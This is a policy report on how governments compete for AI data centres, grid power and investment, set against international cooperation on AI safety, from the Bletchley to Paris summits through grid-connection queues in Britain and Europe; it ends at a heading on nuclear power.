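# How national competition for AI data centres, skills and nuclear power affects international cooperation on AI safety

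## From safety summits to investment announcements: the background

Governments compete for the data centres, electricity and skilled people that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Many also cooperate on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2023 this cooperation led the international agenda, and representatives of the United States, China and Europe met in Britain to discuss how advanced models might help attackers or escape human control. Fifteen months later, at a Paris summit in the same series, the French president announced €109 billion of AI investment and the president of the European Commission announced €200 billion. Some observers say competition has replaced safety. They may be right, but a new administration in Washington, industry lobbying, or a sincere belief that investment and safety support each other could also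 explain part of the change.

### Chips, megawatts and gigawatts

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second, do most of the computing. Operators pack them close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, one common rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, is just over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove the heat from an AI rack, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release the heat into the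 air.

Computing power, or compute, goes first into training, the process by which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. Training a recent frontier model takes about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one of them every second, the job would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time only by running hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once. The final training run of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development, and much of the rest went into experiments and dead ends.

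Each answer from a finished model requires more computation, called inference. A short chatbot reply uses less electricity than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, but ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026. Newer uses also need more energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that generating video, or working through a long task as an "agent", can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Efficiency per task is improving quickly, yet the IEA still expects data centres of all kinds to roughly double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to about 3% of the world total.

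An average American home uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts. One megawatt (MW, a million watts) therefore supplies a little over 800 such homes, and one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) a little over 800,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) rounds the gigawatt figure to a million homes. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt, and the biggest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about seven gigawatts.

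Traditional data centres use 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, while large AI centres can use more than 100 MW. The biggest are now ten times that size. In November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of capacity for its computing hardware alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The whole city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on satellite images and permits, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

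Epoch AI projected that AI data centres in the United States would need a total of 20 to 30 GW of power by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but around 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A middle-sized country can host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but it cannot match the American total without building a great deal of new supply, so each large site it wins matters more.

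Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The IEA calculated that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and expected this to rise by a further 75% in 2026. A government that attracts one such project can announce a sum larger than many ministries' annual budgets, which helps explain why leaders like to make these announcements in person.

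### What governments do together on safety

Multilateral safety work means joint action by several governments to study, test for or limit dangers from advanced AI. It takes several forms, which produce quite different things:

- Summits bring leaders and ministers together and produce signed declarations, along with mandates for further work.
- AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks; they produce test results and testing methods. Britain launched the first at Bletchley Park, and some have since changed their names.
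- The international network of institutes produces common methods and shared test data. Ten countries and the European Union stated their intention to build it in May 2024, in a text that the Australian Government published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
- Scientific reports give governments a common account of the evidence. The main one is the International AI Safety Report, whose writing group the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.
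- Voluntary codes produce promises without legal force. At Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Samsung, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.
- United Nations processes produce General Assembly resolutions and expert recommendations, with a far wider membership than the institutes have. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, has negotiated a treaty on AI.
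- Bilateral talks produce arrangements between two governments, such as cooperation between the British and American institutes on testing models.

Summits are the only part of international cooperation on AI safety that regularly gets television coverage, so judging cooperation by summits alone misses most of it. A shared set of test questions, or a common procedure for checking whether a model helps with biological weapons, may affect safety more than a summit declaration does and still get almost no coverage.

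### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced there that Geneva would host the next summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

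The turn to investment was most visible in Paris. Most of the €109 billion that Emmanuel Macron announced was for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates was to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, followed with InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that €50 billion of this is public money and €150 billion is what companies said they would invest over five years. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the plan includes €20 billion for four "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Commission's initial funding will come from existing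 EU programmes. Both totals are investment pledges by states and companies, which may never spend the money.

The French government's brochure for the summit, Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), covers all three contests in one pitch to investors. It offers 35 sites for data centres, some with room for a gigawatt. It advertises France's surplus electricity, with nuclear power contracts of 10 to 15 years, and special visas for foreign researchers and start-up workers. The brochure also presents France's new institute for AI evaluation and security, launched the month before, which it says allows France to join the international network. France was therefore bidding for data centres while expanding its safety work, and at least on paper it saw no conflict between the two.

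The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the participants' view that delivering AI safety would itself require skills, talent and physical infrastructure. This makes sense, since an institute needs specialists and chips to test a frontier model. Evidence is needed to establish whether a national drive for both leaves the institute better supplied or outbid.

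### Three meanings of displacement

People who say that competition has displaced safety may be making any of three claims, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

Agendas, speeches and summit titles can show whether governments are talking about safety less, and the evidence that they did so at the Paris summit is strong. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussion of risk had been "excised". Companies' safety frameworks and new security threats came up only at side events in hotels around the city, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that Paris would continue what Bletchley began, and his disappointment may have affected his account, but DFRLab also found that attention had moved almost entirely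 to competition.

The claim that governments do less safety work is a different one, and the relevant evidence is staff, budgets, completed tests and published reports, which may not change in line with the speeches. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the collaboration between the British and American institutes as ongoing even while safety was ignored at the summit. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, interpret the British change as a narrowing of focus towards national security. That is plausible, but a new name does not show how many models the staff tested that year, or with whom.

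The strongest claim is that cooperation has failed because governments are competing. This is called crowding out, meaning a fall in safety cooperation that would not have happened without the competition for investment. Economists use the same term for government borrowing that displaces private investment, and they have the same difficulty because nobody can observe what would have happened without the borrowing. Comparing 2023 with 2025 cannot establish crowding out, because too much else changed between those years. Donald Trump returned to the presidency three weeks before the Paris summit and rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. Britain had also changed its government. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave two causes, that leaders wanted to signal their commitment to accelerating AI and that they were adapting to politics after the American election. The first fits crowding out, but the second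 could have produced much the same summit without any competition for data centres.

The split over the Paris summit's final statement does not by itself show that competition for data centres crowded out cooperation on safety. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security, so its stated complaint was too little substance on risk. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Governments do not always give their real reasons, and according to a report in the *Times* the United States had also insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI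 could destroy humanity. Still, neither explanation concerns data centres. Evidence of crowding out would have to come from elsewhere, such as a safety commitment that a government dropped to win a project, or institute staff who left for a national champion and were not replaced.

In July 2025 Fuelle and Lang asked whether national priorities for adoption and investment would leave much room for global collaboration. A more exact question now is whether competition for data centres, electricity and skilled people has reduced governments' joint work on the dangers of frontier AI, or whether that work would have developed the same way without it.

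## How countries compete for data centres

Most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on chips and servers, which cost about the same wherever it is built. A company can therefore consider many countries, and governments compete on the things that differ between them, above all how soon a site can get electricity. Some also offer tax breaks or public money. How governments compete matters for safety cooperation, because a government that offers faster permits gives up different things from one that offers cash.

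### How a company chooses a site

A company planning a large data centre first looks for power that it can use soon. "Power rules everything right now," a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Distance from users matters less, because people rarely notice the fraction of a second a signal takes to travel. It may matter more as self-driving cars and factory robots start to depend on remote models. Privacy laws in many countries also require companies to process some data within the country, so even countries that are slow to supply power get some data centres.

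Governments can influence the choice in several ways:

- Permits. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, obtained its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying.
- Grid access. Officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Britain has AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers discounted electricity, quicker planning decisions and a grid connection up to five years sooner.
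- Land. France has identified twelve sites where the land permitting is already complete, and four more beside power stations.
- Tax relief. India offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign operators that serve customers around the world.
- Public money. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*.
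- Chip access. The US government can decide which countries may buy the most advanced American chips. In 2023 it put the UAE on an export restrictions list because of the country's ties to Chinese technology firms, and the UAE then cut its reliance on Chinese suppliers.
- Guaranteed demand. The European Union (EU) and its member states plan to promise purchases of computing time from centres that do not yet exist, so that the builders can count on part of their future income.

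These offers mostly concern electricity, land and money, and none is a concession on AI safety. Companies may still privately ask for weaker rules, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention that copyright law could affect where companies train models. But a country that wants a data centre can offer many other things before it needs to change its safety policy.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate what these advantages are worth. They compared a hypothetical 100 MW data centre using Nvidia's GB200 chips across ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. A data centre of this size is large but no longer big enough to train a frontier model. For each country, they estimated the cost of equipment, construction, cooling, electricity and staff, as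 well as taxes and the time until the chips are running.

The income estimate is based on a new chip renting for $10 an hour and being busy 70% of the time. The rental price falls as better chips come out, and the operator replaces its chips every four years. A new centre running at full capacity would earn nearly $200 million a month. The centre's life-cycle value is its income minus its costs over twelve years, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. Later sums are discounted by about 6% a year after inflation, so $106 next year counts as $100 today. For the United States, this gives a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion.

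They then changed one assumption at a time to see how much value the American centre would lose.

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| The centre opens a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity prices rise by half | $221 million |
| The centre opens three months late | about $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
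| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| The federal rule allowing immediate tax deduction of equipment ends | $61 million |
| The climate is hot instead of cool like Finland's | $60 million |

A year's delay is the most expensive item, at about 5.5% of the project's value. Most of this loss comes from the model's 6% discount rate. If all the income and costs of a $10 billion project arrive a year late, the project is worth $10 billion divided by 1.06, or $9.43 billion. That is a loss of about $570 million, or 5.7%, which is close to the model's figure. The model uses a 6% rate to suit rich technology companies that pay for construction from their own cash. At a 10% rate, a year's delay to a project of the same value would cost about $900 million.

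The cost is probably higher than $550 million for a company that develops frontier models, because it uses new chips to train its next model. A better model brings in customers and helps the company's researchers work faster. The Carnegie model values computing at its rental price, so it probably doesn't capture this advantage.

Construction costs matter relatively little because computing equipment makes up about 80% of the initial investment. Building is much cheaper in India than in the United States, but Indian projects take longer, and the model ranks India lower.

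### How delays reorder the ranking

The estimated time to power, from a data centre's approval to its first running chips, was shortest in the UAE, at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the other countries fell between two and three years, with Britain at 34 months. South Korea took 40 months and Germany 42. Each figure is the average of two estimates, one for a centre that waits for the grid and one for a centre that starts on behind-the-meter power, generated on its own site. For the United States, these estimates were 30 and 18 months.

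The ranking by value closely follows these times, and a change of a year or less can alter it. The UAE ranks first and the United States second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less.

War could also change the ranking. The main version leaves out the conflict between the United States and Iran, although Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. In one scenario, the war delays Emirati projects by six months, raises construction costs by 10% and adds insurance costs, which puts the UAE 1.7% below the United States. If the delay lasts a year and these costs rise further, the UAE falls to sixth.

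Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They based their times for the United States on twenty large projects in Epoch AI's database. Projects with on-site power took 13 months on average, and those on the grid took 25. They added five months to both figures because the database may over-represent unusually fast projects and because grid queues have lengthened. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company. They have moderate-to-low confidence in their times for every country except the United States. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is therefore too small to be good evidence of a real difference, but the eighteen-month gap between the United States and Germany is less likely to be due to errors in the estimates.

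The model also uses the same income for a data centre in every country. In the paper's check of cloud prices, most countries were within 10% of each other, but prices in South Korea were 23% higher. A 5% rise in income adds about 8.5% to a data centre's value, which is more than the UAE's 3.5% lead over the United States, so strong local demand could make up for slow grid connections.

### Speed or subsidies

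The authors conclude that governments should shorten delays rather than subsidise data centres. They argue that a profitable data centre does not need a subsidy, and that a subsidy must be very large to affect the investment decision. Their figures suggest that subsidies are a little more effective than this. The UAE's lead over the United States is worth about $350 million on a $10 billion project, almost the same as the $338 million that American state tax incentives provide. India's tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW centre more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. Subsidies can therefore move a country up the ranking, but at a high cost. If the American state incentives grew in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would receive about $3.4 billion.

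American states and cities have bid against each other for factories and offices for decades, and research on the results gives governments another reason to be careful. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. The rest would have made a similar choice without the money. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar compared places that won a company with the runners-up. They found that the winners gained an average of about 1,500 jobs in the company's own industry, but they found no strong evidence of wider economic growth.

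These studies cover many industries, and data centres differ from most of them. A data centre employs few people for the money invested in it, so a state that offers incentives to create jobs will probably get fewer for its money. But a computing project can move between states or countries more easily than a factory that needs local suppliers, so incentives may change more decisions about where to build. Bartik's range is a useful warning, but it doesn't apply directly to a gigawatt site.

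Governments that use tax breaks to compete for data centres have less money for everything else they do, including testing AI models. Faster permits cost the treasury little, though a hurried review can miss environmental damage, and connecting a data centre too quickly can strain an old grid. If companies care most about speed, governments can compete hard for data centres without taking much from the budgets of their safety institutes.

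However, if every government approves projects faster, the world may build AI infrastructure sooner, leaving less time to work out how to make the models safe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground on authoritarian states without speeding up construction overall, partly because they think a lead would make careful development easier. But if many countries followed their advice, overall construction would probably speed up too. The supply of chips may limit this acceleration for now. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint in 2026. While that lasts, part of the effect of faster approvals will be to change where companies install the chips they can get.

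### Why governments want computing at home

Data centres bring construction work and tax revenue, but many governments also want them to make their countries more independent. A sovereign AI project is a government-backed project to reduce a country's reliance on foreign AI infrastructure, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 41 in the first half of 2026, and 80% of these were for infrastructure, up from 62% in the previous six months. Cambodia, Ghana, Paraguay and seven other lower- and middle-income countries appeared in the count for the first time.

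The index counts projects, so a modest scheme to rent out computing time carries the same weight as a large cluster. Forty percent of the countries have only one project, and some projects are not yet running. The figures are good evidence that governments everywhere have taken up the idea, but weaker evidence of how much they have built.

Countries' motives vary. Joshi lists national security, economic growth and wanting AI that works in a country's own languages. The UAE also wants a source of income after oil. CNAS says more countries are training models from scratch, instead of adapting foreign ones, because they fear losing access.

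That fear came true for many users in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The projects CNAS had already counted predate the order, but it gave governments outside the United States a strong new argument for building more.

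A country with thousands of chips in its data centres but no model of its own would still have lost access to Anthropic's models. But it could have used those chips to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this kind of control, over how and where a country runs models, realistic for small and middle powers. They think only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power.

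Some governments also hope that hosting data centres will give them international influence. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a British policy paper, gives remaining "in the conversation internationally" as one reason to build them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that countries with a lot of computing power will have more say over international standards, including which safety tests developers must carry out. A government might therefore compete for data centres to gain influence in safety talks. The argument is plausible because a government can inspect data centres on its own territory and threaten to close them. But it is still mainly a prediction, and a government could just as easily use that influence to win better terms for its own companies.

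### Whose data centres they are

A country has less control over data centres on its territory if foreign companies operate them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of it. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%.

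The American share may be higher still, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. American companies accounted for three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. The data have other weaknesses. They come from public reports, cover China poorly, and stop in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the projects in the CNAS index began. The researchers also use the money announced for a project as a measure of its computing power.

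An operator's nationality matters because governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. A European data centre run by an American company therefore falls under two sets of laws. Richardson and colleagues suggest this could help AI governance, because operators could record how AI developers use their chips and check whether the developers keep their commitments. But a government that built the centre to escape American influence may not welcome this.

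Most countries depend on American suppliers for the equipment too. Joshi reports that Nvidia supplied the chips for 52% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracked. India's national AI programme had 38,000 GPUs in early 2026, all from American firms. The UAE has spent far more. After the American restrictions of 2023, it drew closer to the United States and adapted its security standards to American ones, but it gained some bargaining power by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies. Joshi concludes that even the most capable middle powers cannot achieve full sovereignty, and recommends that they spread their dependence among several partners.

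According to CNAS, most sovereign model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of these foreign models are American. Chinese models were almost absent from these projects before 2025 but had reached six countries by mid-2026. The United States and China lead in frontier AI and have so far kept most of their power in the contest for data centres. Safety agreements will depend on what these two countries do.

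### Europe's gigafactories and Stargate

The EU's programme for AI gigafactories shows how slowly public money can turn into computing power. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories, and the first Nvidia chips arrived at Stargate's Abilene site. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips. The Commission had planned to open its formal call for bids by then, as TelcoTitans' *EC’s AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported, but did not open it until 30 July 2026.

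Phillips-Robins and colleagues say in one passage of their study that Abilene's first phase took 13 months, and in another that it took about 16 months from the start of construction. By either figure, OpenAI had a working site in about the time that passed between the European expressions of interest and the call for bids.

The EU's call for bids covers up to seven AI gigafactories and aims at €30 billion of investment, but the EU had committed only about €1 billion, as Stan reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), each centre needs at least €4–5 billion, which private companies must raise in advance. The EU promises to buy computing time once a centre opens, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, but will not pay for construction. The participating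 states must at least match the EU's contribution. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

The call divides the projects into two lots. Agence Europe reports that up to four projects in the first lot can each receive as much as €100 million from the EU in an initial phase and €400 million later. They must start with at least 25,000 advanced processors and eventually install 75,000. Operators are to begin work within 18 months of signing their contracts. A group that signs in mid-2027 could therefore open as late as the end of 2028 with as few as 25,000 chips, three years after Abilene reached 100,000, though its chips would be newer and faster.

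The timetable has since slipped again. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. On 22 October, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that the Commission had extended it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids was probably not a serious problem, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. More significantly, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) records that on 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the first lot to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds. The deadline for the second lot remained 3 December.

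Companies are still interested in AI gigafactories. In mid-November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced that they would bid together for one spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). They had not yet chosen the Swedish site.

The comparison with Stargate is partly unfair. OpenAI needed the Abilene chips for its own work, while the EU has to run an open competition, satisfy many governments and make room for researchers and small companies. Businesses can also build data centres in Europe without the programme. But if delay is as expensive as it is in the Carnegie model, a public guarantee that takes two years to arrange may be worth less to a developer than a quick permit alone.

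The gigafactories will not end Europe's dependence on American suppliers either. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that operators can get chips, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Open Future found that the tender also lets large American cloud companies be main customers, and that their services there may be exempt from the programme's sovereignty conditions. The organisers apparently doubt that European demand will fill the centres at first, so they would rely on these companies, even though the programme is meant to reduce their dominance.

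### Local opposition

A government that offers speed also needs local people to accept the data centres. Polls show that data centres are unpopular in the United States, where residents worry about electricity prices and about AI replacing their jobs. Developers have usually avoided opposition by choosing friendly states and sites far from large cities, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder. Legislators have proposed bills to block new construction in Virginia, long a centre of the industry, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, where regulation is light. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium.

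The authors expect the broadest proposals to fail. But opposition could badly damage the American position without stopping construction, since a one-year delay would be enough to drop the United States to fifth in their ranking. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) makes a similar argument and urges politicians and companies to win public support. Both treat the opposition mainly as an obstacle to American competitiveness. People who think AI is advancing too quickly to be safe may welcome the same delays, although local objections to a particular site may only move the project to another county or country.

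### Britain's Data Centre Covenant

Britain is trying to get public benefits from data centre developers in exchange for helping them build faster. On 28 October 2026 the Treasury published the Data Centre Covenant alongside the budget. The covenant estimates that the country needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about six sites the size of New Carlisle. It encourages all developers to meet a set of tests, and requires those who want extra help for a "strategic" data centre to do so.

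The tests cover electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. Developers must pay for the energy costs they create and agree a local investment plan. They should design new centres so that the whole site uses no more than 1.3 times the electricity its computers use, and send waste heat to nearby homes or businesses where there is a practical use for it. They should also train apprentices and favour British suppliers.

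In return, the government will help qualifying projects get a grid connection sooner and, in exceptional cases, will allow temporary generation on site, as Koopman explains in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026). This is close to what Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend. If a year saved is worth $550 million to the owner of a 100 MW centre, a government that can save that year can ask for a lot in exchange. It could ask for help with safety research as well as parks and apprenticeships.

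The offer works only if the government can deliver the connections and companies want the sites. Microsoft had already withdrawn from a large project in Essex, planned with the British company Nscale, after delays in securing power threatened the timetable. The day after the Covenant appeared, the research group Science Works published an analysis showing that only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant.

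A project with no known tenant may still find one, or may already have one, since developers often keep their customers' names secret. But Will Stone, who contributed to the Science Works analysis, said that demand for computing in Britain might also be low. If so, some of the capacity that ministers are competing for may never be built, whatever incentives they offer, including faster grid connections.

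## How countries compete for electricity, and why nuclear power is part of it

A faster grid connection is valuable because a data centre is often ready before its electricity supply. Building one takes one to two years, while connecting it can take ten in parts of Europe where the grid is congested, according to the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). Many governments also promise nuclear power, although a new reactor usually takes even longer.

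### How much electricity data centres need

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power roughly 95,000 American homes for a year. The whole world used 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, and AI-focused centres' use grew by 50%.

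In April 2026 the IEA forecast that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November, puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). An extra 515 TWh a year is equivalent to a constant 59 gigawatts, or about 65 large reactors running 90% of the time. Construction began on just over 12 GW of reactors worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Few of those will be running by 2030, so most of the new electricity will have to come from other sources.

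The forecast has changed little since 2025 despite the investment boom. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes this to shortages of energy equipment and chips, which limit how fast companies can build. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints alone could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

### From application to live connection

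A developer first asks the grid operator for a connection of a certain size. Engineers simulate the grid with the new load attached, including when a power line or large generator fails, to see what would overload. Their study lists the equipment the operator must add. The project then waits in a queue, and if a project ahead of it drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the study because the spare capacity has changed.

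The operator also needs transformers, which convert the high voltages of long-distance lines to levels a customer can use. Manufacturers build large ones to order. Since before the pandemic, the average wait in North America has risen from one year to more than two, and some orders take five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A site far from a city may also need a new transmission line. A typical line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes. In South Korea, a line from the east coast to the capital region, originally due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule.

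Power stations face similar delays in connecting to the grid. American power projects that connected in 2023 had waited five years on average, up from less than two in the early 2000s. A country can therefore have investors ready to build both a data centre and a power station for it, but be unable to connect either quickly.

Waits for data centres vary widely:

| Place | Wait for a grid connection |
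|---|---|
| United States | One to three years on average, sometimes seven |
| Britain | About three years in Scotland, five or more elsewhere, up to eight |
| European Union | Two to ten years, depending on the country |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | Seven to ten years on average, up to thirteen |
| Netherlands and Frankfurt | Effectively closed to new connections until at least 2030 |
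| Italy and Spain | No firm date, even for some projects with land and permits |

The European averages come from the IEA. The thirteen-year figure and the information about closures come from a study by Maria Nowicka of the think tank Interface, as summarised in *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026). *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays* (Tom's Hardware) gives the American range and describes the problems in Italy and Spain. The eight-year maximum for Britain is from *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (Wired-Gov, 2026).

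Some of these waits are much longer than the Carnegie study's project times for Britain and Germany, partly because that study included data centres that start running on their own power supply. Developers with a choice of sites also avoid the worst queues, and some have reportedly left Germany for Belgium.

Ireland shows how quickly the rules can change. Hajdari reported in May 2026 that a de facto ban in Dublin would last until 2028, but according to The Next Web (2026), the Irish moratorium had already ended in December 2025. A new data centre there must now have enough on-site generation to cover its full grid connection, and its owner must match 80% of its annual demand with investment in Irish renewables. Data centres already use more than 22% of Ireland's electricity, so the country can be selective about new ones.

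### Britain's queue

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the queue of large customers waiting to connect to Britain's grid grew from 41 GW to 125 GW. About 73 GW of this came from 315 data centre projects, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of figures from the energy regulator Ofgem. Great Britain's peak demand in the winter of 2025–26 was 45 GW.

Developers will not build most of these projects. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, found that only about 2 GW of data centres were connected in 2025 and that the system operator expected 8.7 GW by 2036. That increase would be less than a tenth of the queue. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the British government's estimate that the country needs at least 6 GW of capacity for AI alone by 2030.

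A place in the queue costs little and could become very valuable, so developers have good reason to apply before they have a customer. Ofgem's *Curate* (July 2026) proposed a commitment fee for data centres and milestones for them to meet while they wait. This should help serious projects even if no new cables are built. The fee could also favour the largest technology companies, which can pay it more easily than a small British firm can.

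Anthony at GridteamAI thinks high electricity prices are the best single explanation for how little developers have built. Very large business users in Britain paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour in the second half of 2025, while those in France paid 6.23p. At those prices, a 100 MW data centre running constantly would pay about £136 million more a year in Britain than in France, which is close to one month's income for a new centre in the Carnegie model. Speed can still matter more than price, but a difference this large could decide where a developer builds when two countries have similar waits. According to Nowicka's study, OpenAI put projects in Britain and Norway on hold because of high electricity prices.

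### Why nuclear power appeals

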